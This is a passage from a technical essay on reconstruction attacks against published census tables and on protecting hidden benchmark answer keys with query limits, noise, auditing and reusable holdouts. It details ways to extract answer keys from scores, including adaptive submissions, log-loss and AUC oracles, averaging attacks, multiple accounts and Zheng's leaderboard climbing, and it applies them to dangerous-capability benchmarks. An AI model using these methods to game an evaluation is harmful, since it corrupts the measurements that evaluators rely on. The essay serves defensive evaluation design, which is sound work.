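Seven points is also a lot of error to add to a score. The error would be proportionally smaller on a larger test, because √*n* grows more slowly than *n*. With 20,000 items, √*n* is about 141 items, or 0.7 points. This is one reason why a national agency can blur its figures with less loss of accuracy than the owner of a small benchmark can.

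### Rebuilding the 2010 census

The US Census Bureau tried a reconstruction attack on its own publications. For the 2010 census, it had swapped some households and then published more than 150 billion figures, many of them for single census blocks, which can have as few as one resident. Its rules for releasing individual records were much stricter because it assumed that tables were inherently safer than the records behind them. Researchers could have only a 10% sample, with no location more precise than an area of 100,000 people.

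In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023), Abowd, Adams and colleagues, many of them Census Bureau staff, showed how to reconstruct individual records from the published tables. The simplest case is a block in Yankton, South Dakota. One table shows that it had a single resident, who was White. A second shows a man aged 25 to 29, and a third shows that he was not Hispanic. Together, the three tables give his complete record for race, sex, age group and ethnicity.

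For larger blocks, the team had software search for a set of records that would fit 34 of the published tables. They also calculated how far any two such sets could differ. With ages grouped into 38 bands, only one set of records fitted in 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. An attacker could confirm this without seeing any secret data. When the team left out two of the tables, the number of people in such blocks fell to 83 million, so those two tables had exposed another 14 million records.

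The rebuilt records have no names. The second step was to link them by block, sex and age to a file of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates, then copy each person's race and ethnicity into that file. The Bureau could then check the results against the real census forms.

### Was it better than guessing?

Early versions of these results came out between 2019 and 2021, and demographers were not impressed. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, pointed out that only 46.48% of the rebuilt records matched a real person on block, exact age, sex, race and ethnicity, and that the Bureau had not asked how many would match by luck. They simulated 10,000 blocks and drew ages and sexes at random. In 52.6% of cases somebody on the block had that age and sex. Giving everyone the block's most common race and ethnicity is right 77.8%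 of the time, so they expected

0.526 × 0.778 = 40.9%

of purely random records to match.

The calculation was a useful challenge but an unfair comparison. It counts a random record as a match if anyone on the block fits it, so one real person can match many random records. Abowd and colleagues let each real person match only once. Most of the mismatches came from the exact year of age. When ages were grouped into bands, the rebuilt records agreed with the census for 91.9% of the population.

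Ruggles and Van Riper's own figures also showed that chance could not explain the results for the smallest blocks. In blocks with fewer than ten people, random guesses found the right age and sex only 2.6% of the time, while the reconstruction got all four characteristics right in just over 20% of cases. Ruggles says in *Response to Hullman's Blog Post* that this was computer scientist Jessica Hullman's main objection to the paper.

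Another critique, *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022), showed that anyone could guess well by assuming that each person belonged to their block's majority group. It argued that this is not an attack, because the census exists to let people draw such conclusions. Abowd and colleagues accept the principle. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents describe themselves as White alone, so a reader can guess a resident's race whether or not that person filled in the form. They define a breach as something an attacker can learn about a person only because that person's own record went into the tables.

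They therefore looked separately at people who differ from the majority on their block and are the only person there of their sex and age band. The table shows how often an attacker guessed race and ethnicity correctly, using a file of names and birth dates as accurate as the census.

| Method | Everyone | People who stand out, in blocks with one solution |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction from the 2010 tables | 77.9% | 95.2% |
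| Guess the block's most common group | 76.6% | 2.5% |
| Guess in proportion to the block's groups | 66.3% | 20.2% |

For the population as a whole, the reconstruction hardly beats a crude guess. With the less accurate commercial files that an attacker could have bought in 2010, it did worse than the guess, at 41.2% against 45.9%. But for people who stand out, about 95% of the attack's guesses were right, even with the commercial files. It made guesses about only 2.4 million of these people, out of 276 million in the study, and got 2.3 million right.

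Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the published tables, each giving people different identities. The objection was reasonable at the time, because the earlier results did not show whether the solution was unique. Leaving aside exact years of age, the later calculation showed that only one reconstruction is possible for 97 million people, and that no other solution could change more than about a fifth of all records.

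Researchers still disagree about the harm. Ruggles and Van Riper think nobody would go to so much trouble to learn people's age, sex and race, much of which is already in voter and property records. Abowd and colleagues reply that race was only an illustration, and that the same method could reveal that a couple is of the same sex, that a child is adopted, or that a household has more people than its lease allows.

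### What the noise cost

For the 2020 census, the Bureau replaced swapping with differential privacy, adding random noise to most figures below the state level. Abowd and colleagues tested the new system on the 2010 data. The attacker's success rate with people who stand out fell from about 95% to 22%, roughly the same as guessing each answer in proportion to how common it is. Swapping half of all households would have left the success rate above 76%.

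In the same test, with ages in bands, the records rebuilt from the noisy tables matched the real ones for 36.6% of people, and for only 8.0% in blocks with fewer than ten residents. Much of the mismatch is deliberate, but it also means readers get less reliable information about very small places.

Researchers who use such figures had warned about this. Santos-Lozada, Howard and Verdery (2020) calculated death rates with a trial version of the noisy data and found large changes for ethnic minorities and rural areas. Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) found that another trial version tended to undercount people in racially and politically mixed voting precincts, and made it hard to draw electoral districts of equal size.

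The Bureau reduced the noise before it published the final redistricting figures, partly because of such complaints. Abowd and colleagues cite later studies that found the figures suitable for redistricting and about as accurate as swapped data. Those findings answer the criticism for electoral districts, where much of the noise cancels out because each district combines many blocks, but they answer it less well for someone studying one small town.

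### The plan for 2030

The Census Bureau had intended to use differential privacy again in 2030, but the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect on 4 June 2026, forbids it to add noise to any statistical product. Coarsening is now the preferred method, with suppression as a last resort. According to the Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the ban also covers swapping and synthetic data, so the Bureau can't return to its 2010 methods. It plans to release trial data in mid-2027 but has not settled on a design.

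The department argues that noise made people trust the statistics less. Its spokesperson did not respond when NPR asked for examples of the "indiscriminate" use of noise that the department complained of (*A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, 2026). John Abowd, the Bureau's former chief scientist, told NPR that most people who draw electoral maps would probably find the coarsened data unusable.

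Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, objects that coarsening can hide what readers need and still expose the people it should protect. Cynthia Dwork helped to invent differential privacy and has an obvious interest in it, but the example in her guest post is easy to check. A town has one brewery and one bottling company, so an agency publishes only their combined number of employees. The brewery is a public company. If the combined figure is 42 and the brewery's accounts list 30 employees, the bottling company has 12.

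The loss of detail could be large. Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) reports a simulation by the Bureau in which it could publish only 10% of one set of employment statistics without adding noise. The order has already caused delays. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, wrote to the commerce secretary in September about an indefinite delay to the 2025 results of the Bureau's large annual American Community Survey.

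A later administration could revoke the order before 2030. Opponents of the noise have had less success in court. A suit against its use in 2020 failed twice in 2026, first because the plaintiffs had sued too late and then because they lacked standing. Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick* lists the suit as on appeal to the Supreme Court.

### People and items

A benchmark owner who keeps the items secret and publishes scores is in a similar position to the Bureau.

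| Statistical agency | Benchmark owner |
|---|---|
| A person | An item |
| A confidential value, such as the person's race | The correct answer |
| A published total | A model's score |
| A request for another total | Another submission to be scored |
| An outside file of names and birth dates | Textbooks, or other models' answers |
| Giving ages in bands | Rounding the score |
| Blanking a cell that describes few people | Withholding the score on a topic with few items |

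Small cells cause the same problem in benchmarks. Suppose the owner of a 200-item yes/no benchmark reports a separate score for each of 40 topics, with five items in each. A developer whose model scores 100% on a topic knows that all five of its answers are right, and one whose model scores zero knows that the opposite answers are right. A single score for all 200 items reveals far less about individual answers.

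An attack like the one on Netflix could also work on benchmark results. A benchmark's owner might publish item-by-item results for an unnamed model to hide which company's model is dangerous. But a pattern of 200 right and wrong answers is about as distinctive as a list of film ratings, so anyone who later saw the named model's results on the same items could probably match the two.

The argument about guessing also applies to benchmarks. Suppose an attack on the 200-item benchmark recovers 161 answers. A developer whose model already gets 80% right could have produced 160 correct answers without the attack. The important number is how many of the other 40 items the attack gets right, just as the census attack mattered mainly for people whose race an outsider would have guessed wrongly. An owner who tested a release only by the average share of answers recovered could miss this.

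A benchmark differs from the census in several ways. Somebody attacking the census has to work with the tables the Bureau chose to publish, whereas a developer chooses the answers it submits and can work out the key by changing them and watching the score. The developer is more like Dinur and Nissim's attacker, who picks every question. A submission reveals even more than one of that attacker's questions, because every item affects the score, while only a random half of the entries affect the answer to a question. Agencies that answer questions one at a time have sometimes refused the risky ones, and a benchmark owner that runs its own server can do the same.

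A leak is usually less serious for a benchmark owner than for a statistical agency, because the owner can replace the leaked items. The Bureau has promised confidentiality to every person in its data, so even a few exposed records are a failure. If 10 of a benchmark's 200 answers leak, a developer can gain at most five percentage points, and the owner can then retire those items. The owner can also retire the whole set of questions before the leaks add up. Replacing items doesn't help if the leaked answers are hazardous, so for those items even one leak is a failure.

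The biggest difference is that a statistical agency wants to publish accurate totals, while the owner of a dangerous-capability benchmark may want to hide a model's overall score, because a developer can use it to choose between versions of the model. Researchers designed differential privacy for the agency's purpose, to protect individual records while keeping totals accurate. Adding just enough noise to the scores to protect the answer key would keep the test valid for longer, but a large benchmark needs very little noise for this, so the developer could still see which version was best. To prevent that, the owner would have to report something much cruder, such as whether the model passed a threshold, or tell the developer nothing at all.

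## Hiding the answers behind a server that limits queries

A benchmark's owner can also keep the answer key on an evaluation server, which scores a submitted model or its answers and returns a result. Limiting the number of attempts makes the key harder to work out, and for a yes/no test the owner can use simple arithmetic to calculate how low the limit has to be.

### From submission to score

A developer can submit a list of answers, give access to its model, or hand over the model itself. Machine-learning competitions mostly use lists of answers. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a typical contest, in which the organiser publishes the test questions, withholds the answers and ranks each team by its best submission. This method suits a dangerous-capability benchmark only if the questions are harmless by themselves, as is also true of a hashed answer key. The owner also can't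 tell where the answers came from, so a developer could submit answers it had paid a virologist to write.

The owner can instead put the questions to the model through the developer's online service. This hides the questions from the public but not from the developer. If the developer hands over the model, the owner can run the test on its own machines and show nobody the questions, though few companies would readily share a valuable model.

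The server marks the submitted answers. Kaggle, the most widely used competition platform, divides the test items into two parts. Contestants see their scores on one part during the contest, and their scores on the other part decide the final ranking. Kaggle also limits how often people can submit and, to some extent, how precise a score they see.

The owner has to decide whether the limit on attempts applies to each account, each company or each model. A run that crashes should count toward the limit if the developer got any part of a score from it. Otherwise developers would have a reason to make runs crash.

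### How exact totals give away the key

Suppose the questions in the 200-item yes/no benchmark are public and the server returns the exact number of correct answers. A developer that submits one full set of answers, then changes each answer in turn, will have the whole key after 201 submissions. (It can skip the last one and work out that answer from the first total.)

Changing several answers at once is faster. For example, on a test with five yes-or-no items, A to E, a developer first answers yes to everything and scores 3, so three of the correct answers are yes. It then makes three more submissions, each answering no to three items and yes to the other two.

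| Switched to no | Score | Yeses among the three |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, D | 2 | 2 |
| A, C, D | 0 | 3 |
| B, C, D | 2 | 2 |

A switch loses a point if the correct answer is yes and gains one if it is no, so each score shows how many of the three are yes. The three counts add up to 7. That sum includes A, B and C twice each and D three times, so it can be odd only if D is yes. Subtracting D from each count leaves one yes between A and B, two between A and C, and one between B and C, so A and C are yes and B is no. That accounts for all three yeses, so E is no, and four submissions have revealed all five answers.

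The saving grows with the number of items. Mathematicians know the problem of recovering the key from scores as that of finding counterfeit coins with a scale that gives exact weights. For a large number of coins *n*, the best methods need about 2*n* / log₂ *n* weighings, or 52 for 200 items. Random submissions do almost as well. After 58 of them, the expected number of wrong keys that still fit every score is about 0.002. Finding the correct key could then take a lot of computing, but a developer who makes a few more submissions can choose sets that keep the calculation easy, as in the example.

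No method can guarantee the full key in fewer than 27 submissions. There are 2²⁰⁰ possible keys, and each score is one of 201 numbers, from 0 to 200. Twenty-six scores can come out in at most 201²⁶ ways, which is less than 2²⁰⁰, so at least two different keys would produce the same 26 scores. In terms of bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes/no question, each score carries at most log₂ 201 = 7.65 bits, and

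200 / 7.65 = 26.1.

Real attacks need more than 27 submissions because some scores are much more likely than others. A random set of answers nearly always gets between 80 and 120 right, so its score provides only about 4.9 bits of information. But developers rarely start with no information about the answers. If a model already gets 80% of the items right, only about 144 bits are missing, and the theoretical minimum falls to about 19 submissions.

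### Once a day, once a month or once per release

The table shows how long a developer would need to recover the whole key under three limits, assuming it releases four models a year.

| Method | Submissions | One a day | One a month | One per release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 201 | 7 months | 17 years | 50 years |
| Well-chosen sets | About 52 | 7 weeks | 4 years | 13 years |
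| Theoretical minimum | 27 | 4 weeks | 2 years | 7 years |

A daily limit allows far too many queries for a test of this size. A monthly limit would probably protect the full answer key for as long as the benchmark stays useful, but a developer can raise its score without it. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) simulates an attacker who submits sets of random answers, reverses any set that scores below half, and then answers each item by a majority vote of the sets. On a test of 1,000 items, the score rose from 50% to about 80% within 1,000 submissions. On 200 items, a year of monthly submissions would raise a pure guesser's score to roughly 58%.

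This attack can work even if the developer never sees the questions. A model could hash each question and use the result to answer yes or no, so that its answers look random but are the same every time. The developer tries several such rules, keeps or reverses each one according to its score, and builds a model that answers by majority vote of the resulting rules. *AuditLock* (2026), a paper on checking synthetic data before release, uses a similar construction to show that an auditor can't safely let people query one hidden sample without limit.

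A developer can also use twelve attempts a year to compare twelve versions of its model, without any trickery. A limit of one attempt per release reduces this problem, because by then the developer has usually finished most of the training and can use the score only to guide the next model. But governments and the developer may want results earlier, while there is still time to act on them.

### Scores that take confidence into account

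The owner may want to measure how confident a model is in its answers, since people can make better use of a model's advice when its confidence indicates whether it is right. A common measure is log-loss, for which lower scores are better. It is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct answer.

Log-loss can reveal much more than a count of correct answers. Suppose a developer gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 on one item and 0.99 on another. The average loss is 0.06 if both answers are yes, 1.16 if only the second is, 2.36 if only the first is, and 3.45 if neither is, so a single score reveals both answers.

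Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, used this method in a real contest to sort medical images of the cervix into three categories. The server allowed five submissions a day and returned the log-loss on all 512 test images. In each submission, Whitehill gave carefully chosen probabilities to four images, later six, and gave the other unknown images equal probabilities for all three categories. The attack recovered all 512 labels in under 100 submissions, or about three weeks at five a day. Whitehill ranked fourth out of 848 with a perfect score, without training a model. When the organisers ranked everyone on a larger test set, three quarters of it new, Whitehill fell to 225th.

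In theory, one submission would have been enough. *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) shows how to assign a different prime number to each item and choose the probabilities so that the score encodes the product of the primes assigned to items whose answer is yes. If the product is 165, which is 3 × 5 × 11, the answers to the items assigned 3, 5 and 11 are yes and all the others are no. This requires a score with unlimited precision. With limited precision and small errors in the score, the number of submissions needed grows roughly as *n* / log *n*, the same rate as for exact counts.

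Another common measure is AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher probability of yes to a randomly chosen yes item than to a randomly chosen no item. *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (Whitehill, 2015) gives an example in which a contestant submits probabilities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4 for four items and gets an AUC of 0.75. The only answer key that fits this score has yes for the first and third items and no for the other two. Reporting AUC is less risky on longer tests, because the number of keys that fit one score grows exponentially with the number of items.

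An owner can apply the counting argument to any of these measures by working out how many different values the server could return. If the server accepts only probabilities between 1% and 99% and rounds the log-loss to two decimal places, there are about 460 possible values, or 8.8 bits, which is not much more than an exact count gives. Whitehill advises ranking contestants only on items that the server never scored for them during the contest. An owner could also calculate log-loss privately and return only the number of correct answers.

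### Refusing risky questions

Computer scientists have tried since the 1970s to improve on a fixed query limit. In query auditing, a database checks each new question against its past answers and withholds the answer if the combination would reveal a secret.

Early databases used a simpler rule and refused questions about small groups. Suppose a database refuses any question about fewer than five people, and a town has 30 bakers, one of them a woman. Anyone who wants her income can ask for the total income of all 30 bakers, then of the 29 men, and subtract. The description "male bakers in the town" is called a tracker, because it lets the attacker reach a group too small to ask about directly. Denning, Denning and Schwartz showed in *The Tracker* (1979) that people can almost always get around a size limit in this way.

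The two groups in this attack share 29 people, so an obvious remedy is to limit the overlap between questions as well. In *Secure Databases* (1979), Dobkin, Jones and Lipton worked out how much protection this gives. If every question covers at least *k* records, no two questions share more than *r*, and the attacker already knows *l* of the values, then finding another takes at least

(2*k* − (*l* + 1)) / *r*

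questions. With groups of at least 20, an overlap of at most five and no prior knowledge, the formula gives 7.8, so the first seven answers are safe. The rule is no use for a benchmark whose server always scores all 200 items, because any two submissions overlap completely.

Checking a new question against everything already answered is more flexible, but it can be hard to compute. For totals of ordinary numbers such as salaries, the check is routine algebra. Yes/no secrets are harder because each value has to be 0 or 1, which can rule out solutions that the algebra allows. Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides, gives the example

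x + y + w = 1,  y + z = 1,  x + z = 1.

If the letters can stand for any numbers, there are many solutions. If each has to be 0 or 1, the only solution is x = y = 0 and w = z = 1, so the three totals reveal all four secrets. Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan proved that checking whether a set of totals reveals any yes/no value is coNP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is always fast. A good solver might still handle a few dozen totals on 200 items.

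Refusing to answer a query can also reveal information. In an example that Shmatikov credits to Kobbi Nissim, somebody asks a database for the sum of three numbers and gets 15, then asks for the largest and gets a refusal. The database would refuse only if the answer gave away one of the numbers. Here that happens only if the largest is 5, which means all three are 5. Similarly, if a benchmark server withheld the score on a three-item topic whenever a model got all three right or all three wrong, the developer would know that one of these had happened and could probably guess which.

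### Refusals that reveal nothing

Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005) proposed in *Simulatable auditing* that the auditor should decide whether to refuse a new question without looking at its true answer, using only the question, the earlier questions and the answers already given. The person asking has the same information and could have predicted a refusal, so the refusal reveals nothing.

In the example above, the sum is 15, so the largest number might be 5, which would reveal all three numbers. The auditor therefore refuses to reveal the largest number, whatever it is. This rule also blocks harmless questions. If the numbers were 1, 4 and 10, the answer "10" would not have shown which of the three was 10.

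On a yes/no benchmark, the auditor would have to refuse the very first submission, because a perfect score would reveal all 200 answers and the auditor can't rule one out without looking at the key. Kenthapadi and colleagues also proposed a probabilistic version, in which the auditor answers if the reply is unlikely to change an attacker's beliefs about any one value by much. A random submission has one chance in 2²⁰⁰ of a perfect score, so this auditor could reply. But it has to assume how much the attacker already knows, and a developer with a good model knows far more than someone guessing at random.

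Auditing can be less restrictive on other kinds of data. In *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing*, Nabar, Marthi and colleagues (2006) concluded that an auditor can protect the secrets in a large database while refusing few queries for sums. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* instead calculates what each refusal has revealed and takes that into account when judging later queries.

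A plain limit on attempts also produces refusals that reveal nothing about the answers, because they depend only on the number of earlier submissions. It needs no difficult computation. But a developer can still learn an answer by comparing the scores of two submissions that differ only in that answer. Ten attempts could therefore reveal nine answers for certain, which would add at most 4.5 percentage points to the developer's score. The owner could also refuse any submission that closely resembles an earlier one, and these refusals would reveal nothing because the developer could predict them. This rule would stop a developer from changing one answer at a time, but it would not stop faster attacks, in which submissions typically differ on about half the items.

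### One developer, many accounts

All these limits assume that the server can identify who sends each query. *The future of statistical disclosure control* (2018) lists collusion between users and the work of tracking past queries as the two main problems with restricting queries.

In 2015, the organisers of ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, announced that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to get around the limit of two submissions a week. The team had made about 200 submissions in under six months, and the organisers barred it for a year.

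An attacker can still recover the answers if the server hides the scores and publishes only a ranking. Zheng describes an attacker with two accounts, one ranked just above the other. The attacker copies the leading account's answers, changes one of them and submits the result from the trailing account. The change was right if that account moves into the lead, and wrong otherwise. The attacker then repeats this, alternating between the accounts, until they have the whole answer key.

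Separate companies could also pool their results. Under a limit of one attempt a month, five developers have 60 attempts a year between them, enough to recover the whole 200-item key. Rivals may be unlikely to cooperate this closely, but a parent company and its subsidiaries easily could. The benchmark's owner could set a single limit shared by all developers, but the first few might use it up.

A developer can easily evade a per-model query limit by retraining a model for an hour and submitting it again under a new version number. The benchmark's owner could count all models derived from the same base model as one, but it would have to either rely on the developer to disclose their origins or compare the models' answers. Two models submitted honestly may also give similar answers, so similarity alone is weak evidence of cheating.

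Identity checks should work better for dangerous-capability benchmarks than they do on Kaggle, because only a few companies train the most capable models. The benchmark's owner can sign an agreement with each parent company, count queries from its subsidiaries and contractors towards the same limit, and require somebody senior to vouch for each submission.

These checks are less useful for downloadable models, since someone can alter a copy and submit it as a new model. If the questions are public, a public leaderboard also leaks information about the answers. Anyone can run the downloadable models on the questions and match their answers to the published scores, which reveals as much as submitting those answers would, without using up any queries. Models tend to make the same mistakes, so each of these scores should reveal less than the score of a well-chosen submission.

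### How much contestants overfit in practice

The attackers described so far were all trying to extract answers, but most contestants just keep submitting their best model, and they seem to overfit much less. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) covered 120 Kaggle contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. It compared the scores contestants saw during each contest with their scores on the hidden items that decided the result.

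The two scores were usually very close. Even among the best submissions, overfitting typically accounted for less than one percentage point of accuracy. The few contests with large gaps tended to have unusual test sets. One had only 90 visible items, another drew about 4,000 items from just seven people, and a third had not split its items at random.

These results are only partly reassuring for the owner of a 200-item benchmark. The four most popular contests that Roelofs and colleagues examined in detail had between 3,171 and more than 500,000 visible items, so the contest with 90 is a closer comparison. Kaggle's contestants also had a reason not to overfit, because they knew the hidden items would decide the prize, but a developer whose visible score is also its final score doesn't have that reason.

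Blum and Hardt's experiments show how much the contestant's intentions matter. On real submissions from one Kaggle contest, the visible scores were about as accurate as chance would allow. When they simulated a deliberate attack on the same kind of scoring, the scores rapidly became less accurate as submissions added up.

Some contestants fall between these two extremes. In a contest to detect signs of the Higgs boson, one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its visible score. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team led the visible ranking but finished eighth. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) warns that contestants may also work out the hidden answers to train on them.

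There is less evidence about language models. *MS MARCO* (2021) examined a leaderboard for systems that find documents relevant to a search query. The top system on 5,793 visible queries came about third or fourth on a private set of only 45, so the difference could easily be chance. *MLE-bench* (2024) tests AI agents on past Kaggle contests. It compares the agents with the final rankings because it found that some human entries had overfitted to the visible rankings.

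Roelofs and colleagues concluded that contestants found it easier to make real progress than to overfit substantially. That is good for an ordinary benchmark, but when the benchmark measures a dangerous skill, it suggests that a developer that honestly uses its limited attempts to improve its score will mostly make its model better at that skill.

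## Adding noise to scores and reporting them coarsely

Besides limiting a developer's attempts, the benchmark's owner can reduce how much the developer learns from each score by adding random noise to it or reporting it coarsely, for instance in bands.

### What differential privacy guarantees

On a benchmark, the records that differential privacy protects are the items with their answers. Take two answer keys, *K* and *K′*, that differ in a single answer. A method of reporting scores, *M*, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *O* of possible results,

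Pr[*M*(*K*) ∈ *O*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*K′*) ∈ *O*] + δ.

If δ is zero and ε is 0.5, no result can be more than e^0.5, or 1.65, times as likely under one key as under the other. A developer that thinks "yes" and "no" equally likely for some item can be at most 62% sure of the answer after seeing the score. The guarantee holds however much the developer knows about the other items and whatever it calculates from the result. A small δ allows a tiny chance that the guarantee fails.

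Warner's spinning pointer fits the same definition. Somebody who has cheated on their taxes answers "yes" three times as often as somebody who hasn't, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

NIST considers differential privacy relatively mature but warns that a lack of standards makes it hard to use well. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's advice on how to assess claims a software vendor might make, such as that its product makes re-identification impossible. A benchmark owner who advertises "differentially private scores" should at least publish ε, δ and the number of scores those parameters cover.

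The usual way to meet the definition is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and tails that fall away exponentially. The scale of the noise is

*b* = Δ / ε,

where Δ is the most that one record can change the result. On the 200-item benchmark, one answer changes the score by half a percentage point. At ε = 0.5 the scale is therefore 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 point, and the standard deviation is √2 times that, or about 1.4 points. This is a small price, because the choice of items already gives the score a standard error of about 3.5 points.

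The noise needed for each score rises quickly as more scores are released, because the privacy losses add up. Two scores released at ε = 0.5 each have a combined ε of 1. If the owner splits a total privacy budget of ε = 1 equally among 20 scores, each gets an ε of 0.05, which requires noise with a scale of 10 points and a standard deviation of about 14. A model that got 61% right would then have a 5% chance of a reported score below 31% or above 91%.

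Noise from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution does somewhat better here if the owner accepts a δ of 0.00001. For *k* scores, the standard formula gives a standard deviation of

(Δ√*k* / ε) × √(2 ln(1.25 / δ)) = 0.5 × √20 × 4.84 ≈ 11 points.

A tighter calculation reduces this to about 8 points. Laplace noise grows in proportion to the number of scores, while Gaussian noise grows only with its square root. By the standard formula, Laplace noise is smaller for up to 11 scores and Gaussian noise is smaller for 12 or more.

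### Why small benchmarks run out of budget

A single answer affects the score less on a longer test, so the owner can protect that answer with less noise. The table assumes Laplace noise and a total ε of 1.

| Items | Standard error from the choice of items | Noise per score, if 20 scores share the budget | Scores available before noise exceeds that standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.5 points | 14 points | 5 |
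| 2,000 | 1.1 points | 1.4 points | 15 |
| 20,000 | 0.35 points | 0.14 points | 50 |

With 200 items, the owner can release five scores before the noise becomes the main source of error. Once the budget runs out, the owner has to stop reporting, accept weaker protection or write new items. Starting with 20,000 items would avoid the problem but would cost nearly $1 million at WMDP's average price per item.

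Separate scores for small topics need even more noise. If the 200 items cover 40 topics with five items each, one answer changes a topic's score by 20 points. At ε = 0.5, the noise on each topic score would have a standard deviation of 57 points, which makes the scores worthless.

A small benchmark also gets little help from the theory that connects privacy to overfitting. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, proved that somebody who sees hidden data only through a differentially private method will rarely find a model that does much better on those data than on new data of the same kind. The chance of a gap larger than ε is at most

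6 × e^(−ε²*n*).

With ε = 0.1 (a gap of 10 percentage points), the limit is about one in 80 million for 2,000 items but 0.81 for 200 items, which is almost no guarantee.

### Averaging the noise away

Noise gives much weaker protection without a limit on submissions. Suppose the server adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 points to every score. A developer that submits the same answers 200 times and averages the results will have a standard error of 0.1 points. Possible scores are half a point apart, so the developer can nearly always work out the exact score. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* describes this attack and suggests that servers reject repeated submissions.

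Another remedy is to add the same noise each time somebody repeats a question. The Australian Bureau of Statistics used a version of this in TableBuilder, an online tool for making tables from the census. TableBuilder added a small random number within fixed limits to each count, and used the same number whenever two questions picked out exactly the same people. It also reported very small counts as zero.

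Asghar and Kaafar (2019), in *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms*, got around this by asking different questions that had the same true answer. For example, someone can count a suburb's residents by splitting them into two age groups and adding the two counts. Every split gives the same true total, but the groups contain different people, so the noise differs and averaging the totals from many splits cancels it out.

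Asghar and Kaafar tested their attack on made-up records, using the same algorithm as TableBuilder, to avoid exposing real people. When the noise changed each count by at most two, they recovered the exact number of people with each of more than 100 values of one characteristic, using 400 questions per value. They also recovered small counts that the tool had reported as zero. An attacker could also work out the size of the noise if the agency kept it secret. For noise of up to five in either direction, 200 questions were enough to do this more than 95% of the time. They concluded that the soundest remedy was to add more noise as the number of questions grows, as differential privacy requires.

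The same method works on a benchmark. Suppose the server adds −1, 0 or +1 to the number of correct answers, and always adds the same amount to the same submission. A developer divides the 200 items into three groups and makes three submissions, each reversing its answers in one group. The true counts for these submissions add up to 200 plus the original count, so the developer gets a new estimate of its original score without resubmitting the original answers. Averaging the estimates from 50 different divisions, which takes 150 submissions, reduces the standard error to 0.2 of an item, which is usually enough to find the exact count.

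### The attack on Diffix

A developer that wants a benchmark's answers can combine many noisy scores and search for the answer key that best fits them. In *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, Cohen and Nissim (2018) used this method to recover data from Diffix, a commercial product from Aircloak that answered unlimited questions about confidential databases. Diffix based its noise on the wording of each question and the records that question covered. Each extra condition added another layer of noise, and the system blocked many kinds of question that might help an attacker.

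Aircloak invited researchers to attack the system and offered prizes of up to $5,000. Cohen and Nissim chose a table of 827 real loans from a Czech bank and tried to find out which loans had a particular status, knowing only the clients' identification numbers. They needed counts for many random groups of clients, but listing the members of a group would have added too much noise. So they selected clients with a formula that multiplied the identification number by a prime, raised the result to a power and checked one of its digits. Each version of the formula picked out an almost random group with very few conditions.

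They asked 3,500 questions about each of four ranges of clients. Each range contained 73 to 142 loans, and the noise in the answers had a standard deviation of 4. They then used linear programming to find the list of loans with the smallest total error, and this list was completely correct for all four ranges.

Cohen and Nissim also simulated questions in which every record adds to or subtracts from the answer, which is how items affect a benchmark score. With 100 records and noise of 4, the attack passed 95% accuracy after 1,050 questions and 99% after 2,050. A 100-item yes/no benchmark with four points of noise would be about as vulnerable. At one submission a day, 1,050 submissions take almost three years, so a strict limit on submissions would do more to stop this attack than the noise would.

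Aircloak said it had fixed the weakness. A later version, described in *Diffix Elm* (2022), does not let people specify which individuals a count includes. The same attack then works only if the data has a text column with a good deal of randomness, such as randomly assigned identifiers, and the attacker already knows its values. A benchmark server can't copy this fix, because anyone who submits a list of answers decides how each item affects the score.

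### Reusing a hidden test

Some methods are designed specifically to let people test many models on the same hidden items. Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout, in which a developer can study one set of items freely, while a server keeps a second set hidden. Their main version, Thresholdout, works as follows:

1. The developer submits a model, and the server calculates its score on both sets.
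2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, such as four points, the server returns only the score on the open set. Small amounts of noise blur the threshold.
3. If they differ by more, the server returns the hidden score with noise and deducts one from a budget for overfitting.
4. When the budget runs out, the server stops answering.

If a developer's results carry over to the hidden items, it learns almost nothing about those items and uses none of the budget. The number of models it can test grows exponentially with the number of hidden items, as long as it doesn't overfit too often.

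To demonstrate the method, Dwork and colleagues generated data with 10,000 variables and random labels, so that no model could truly do better than 50%. They built a model from up to 500 variables that seemed to predict the label on both an open set and a hidden set of 10,000 records each. When they reused the hidden set in the ordinary way, the model scored over 63% on it. Thresholdout reported a score close to 50%, though it could be off by up to four points. The experiment used less cautious settings than the proof requires, so it shows that the method can work in practice but does not test the guarantee.

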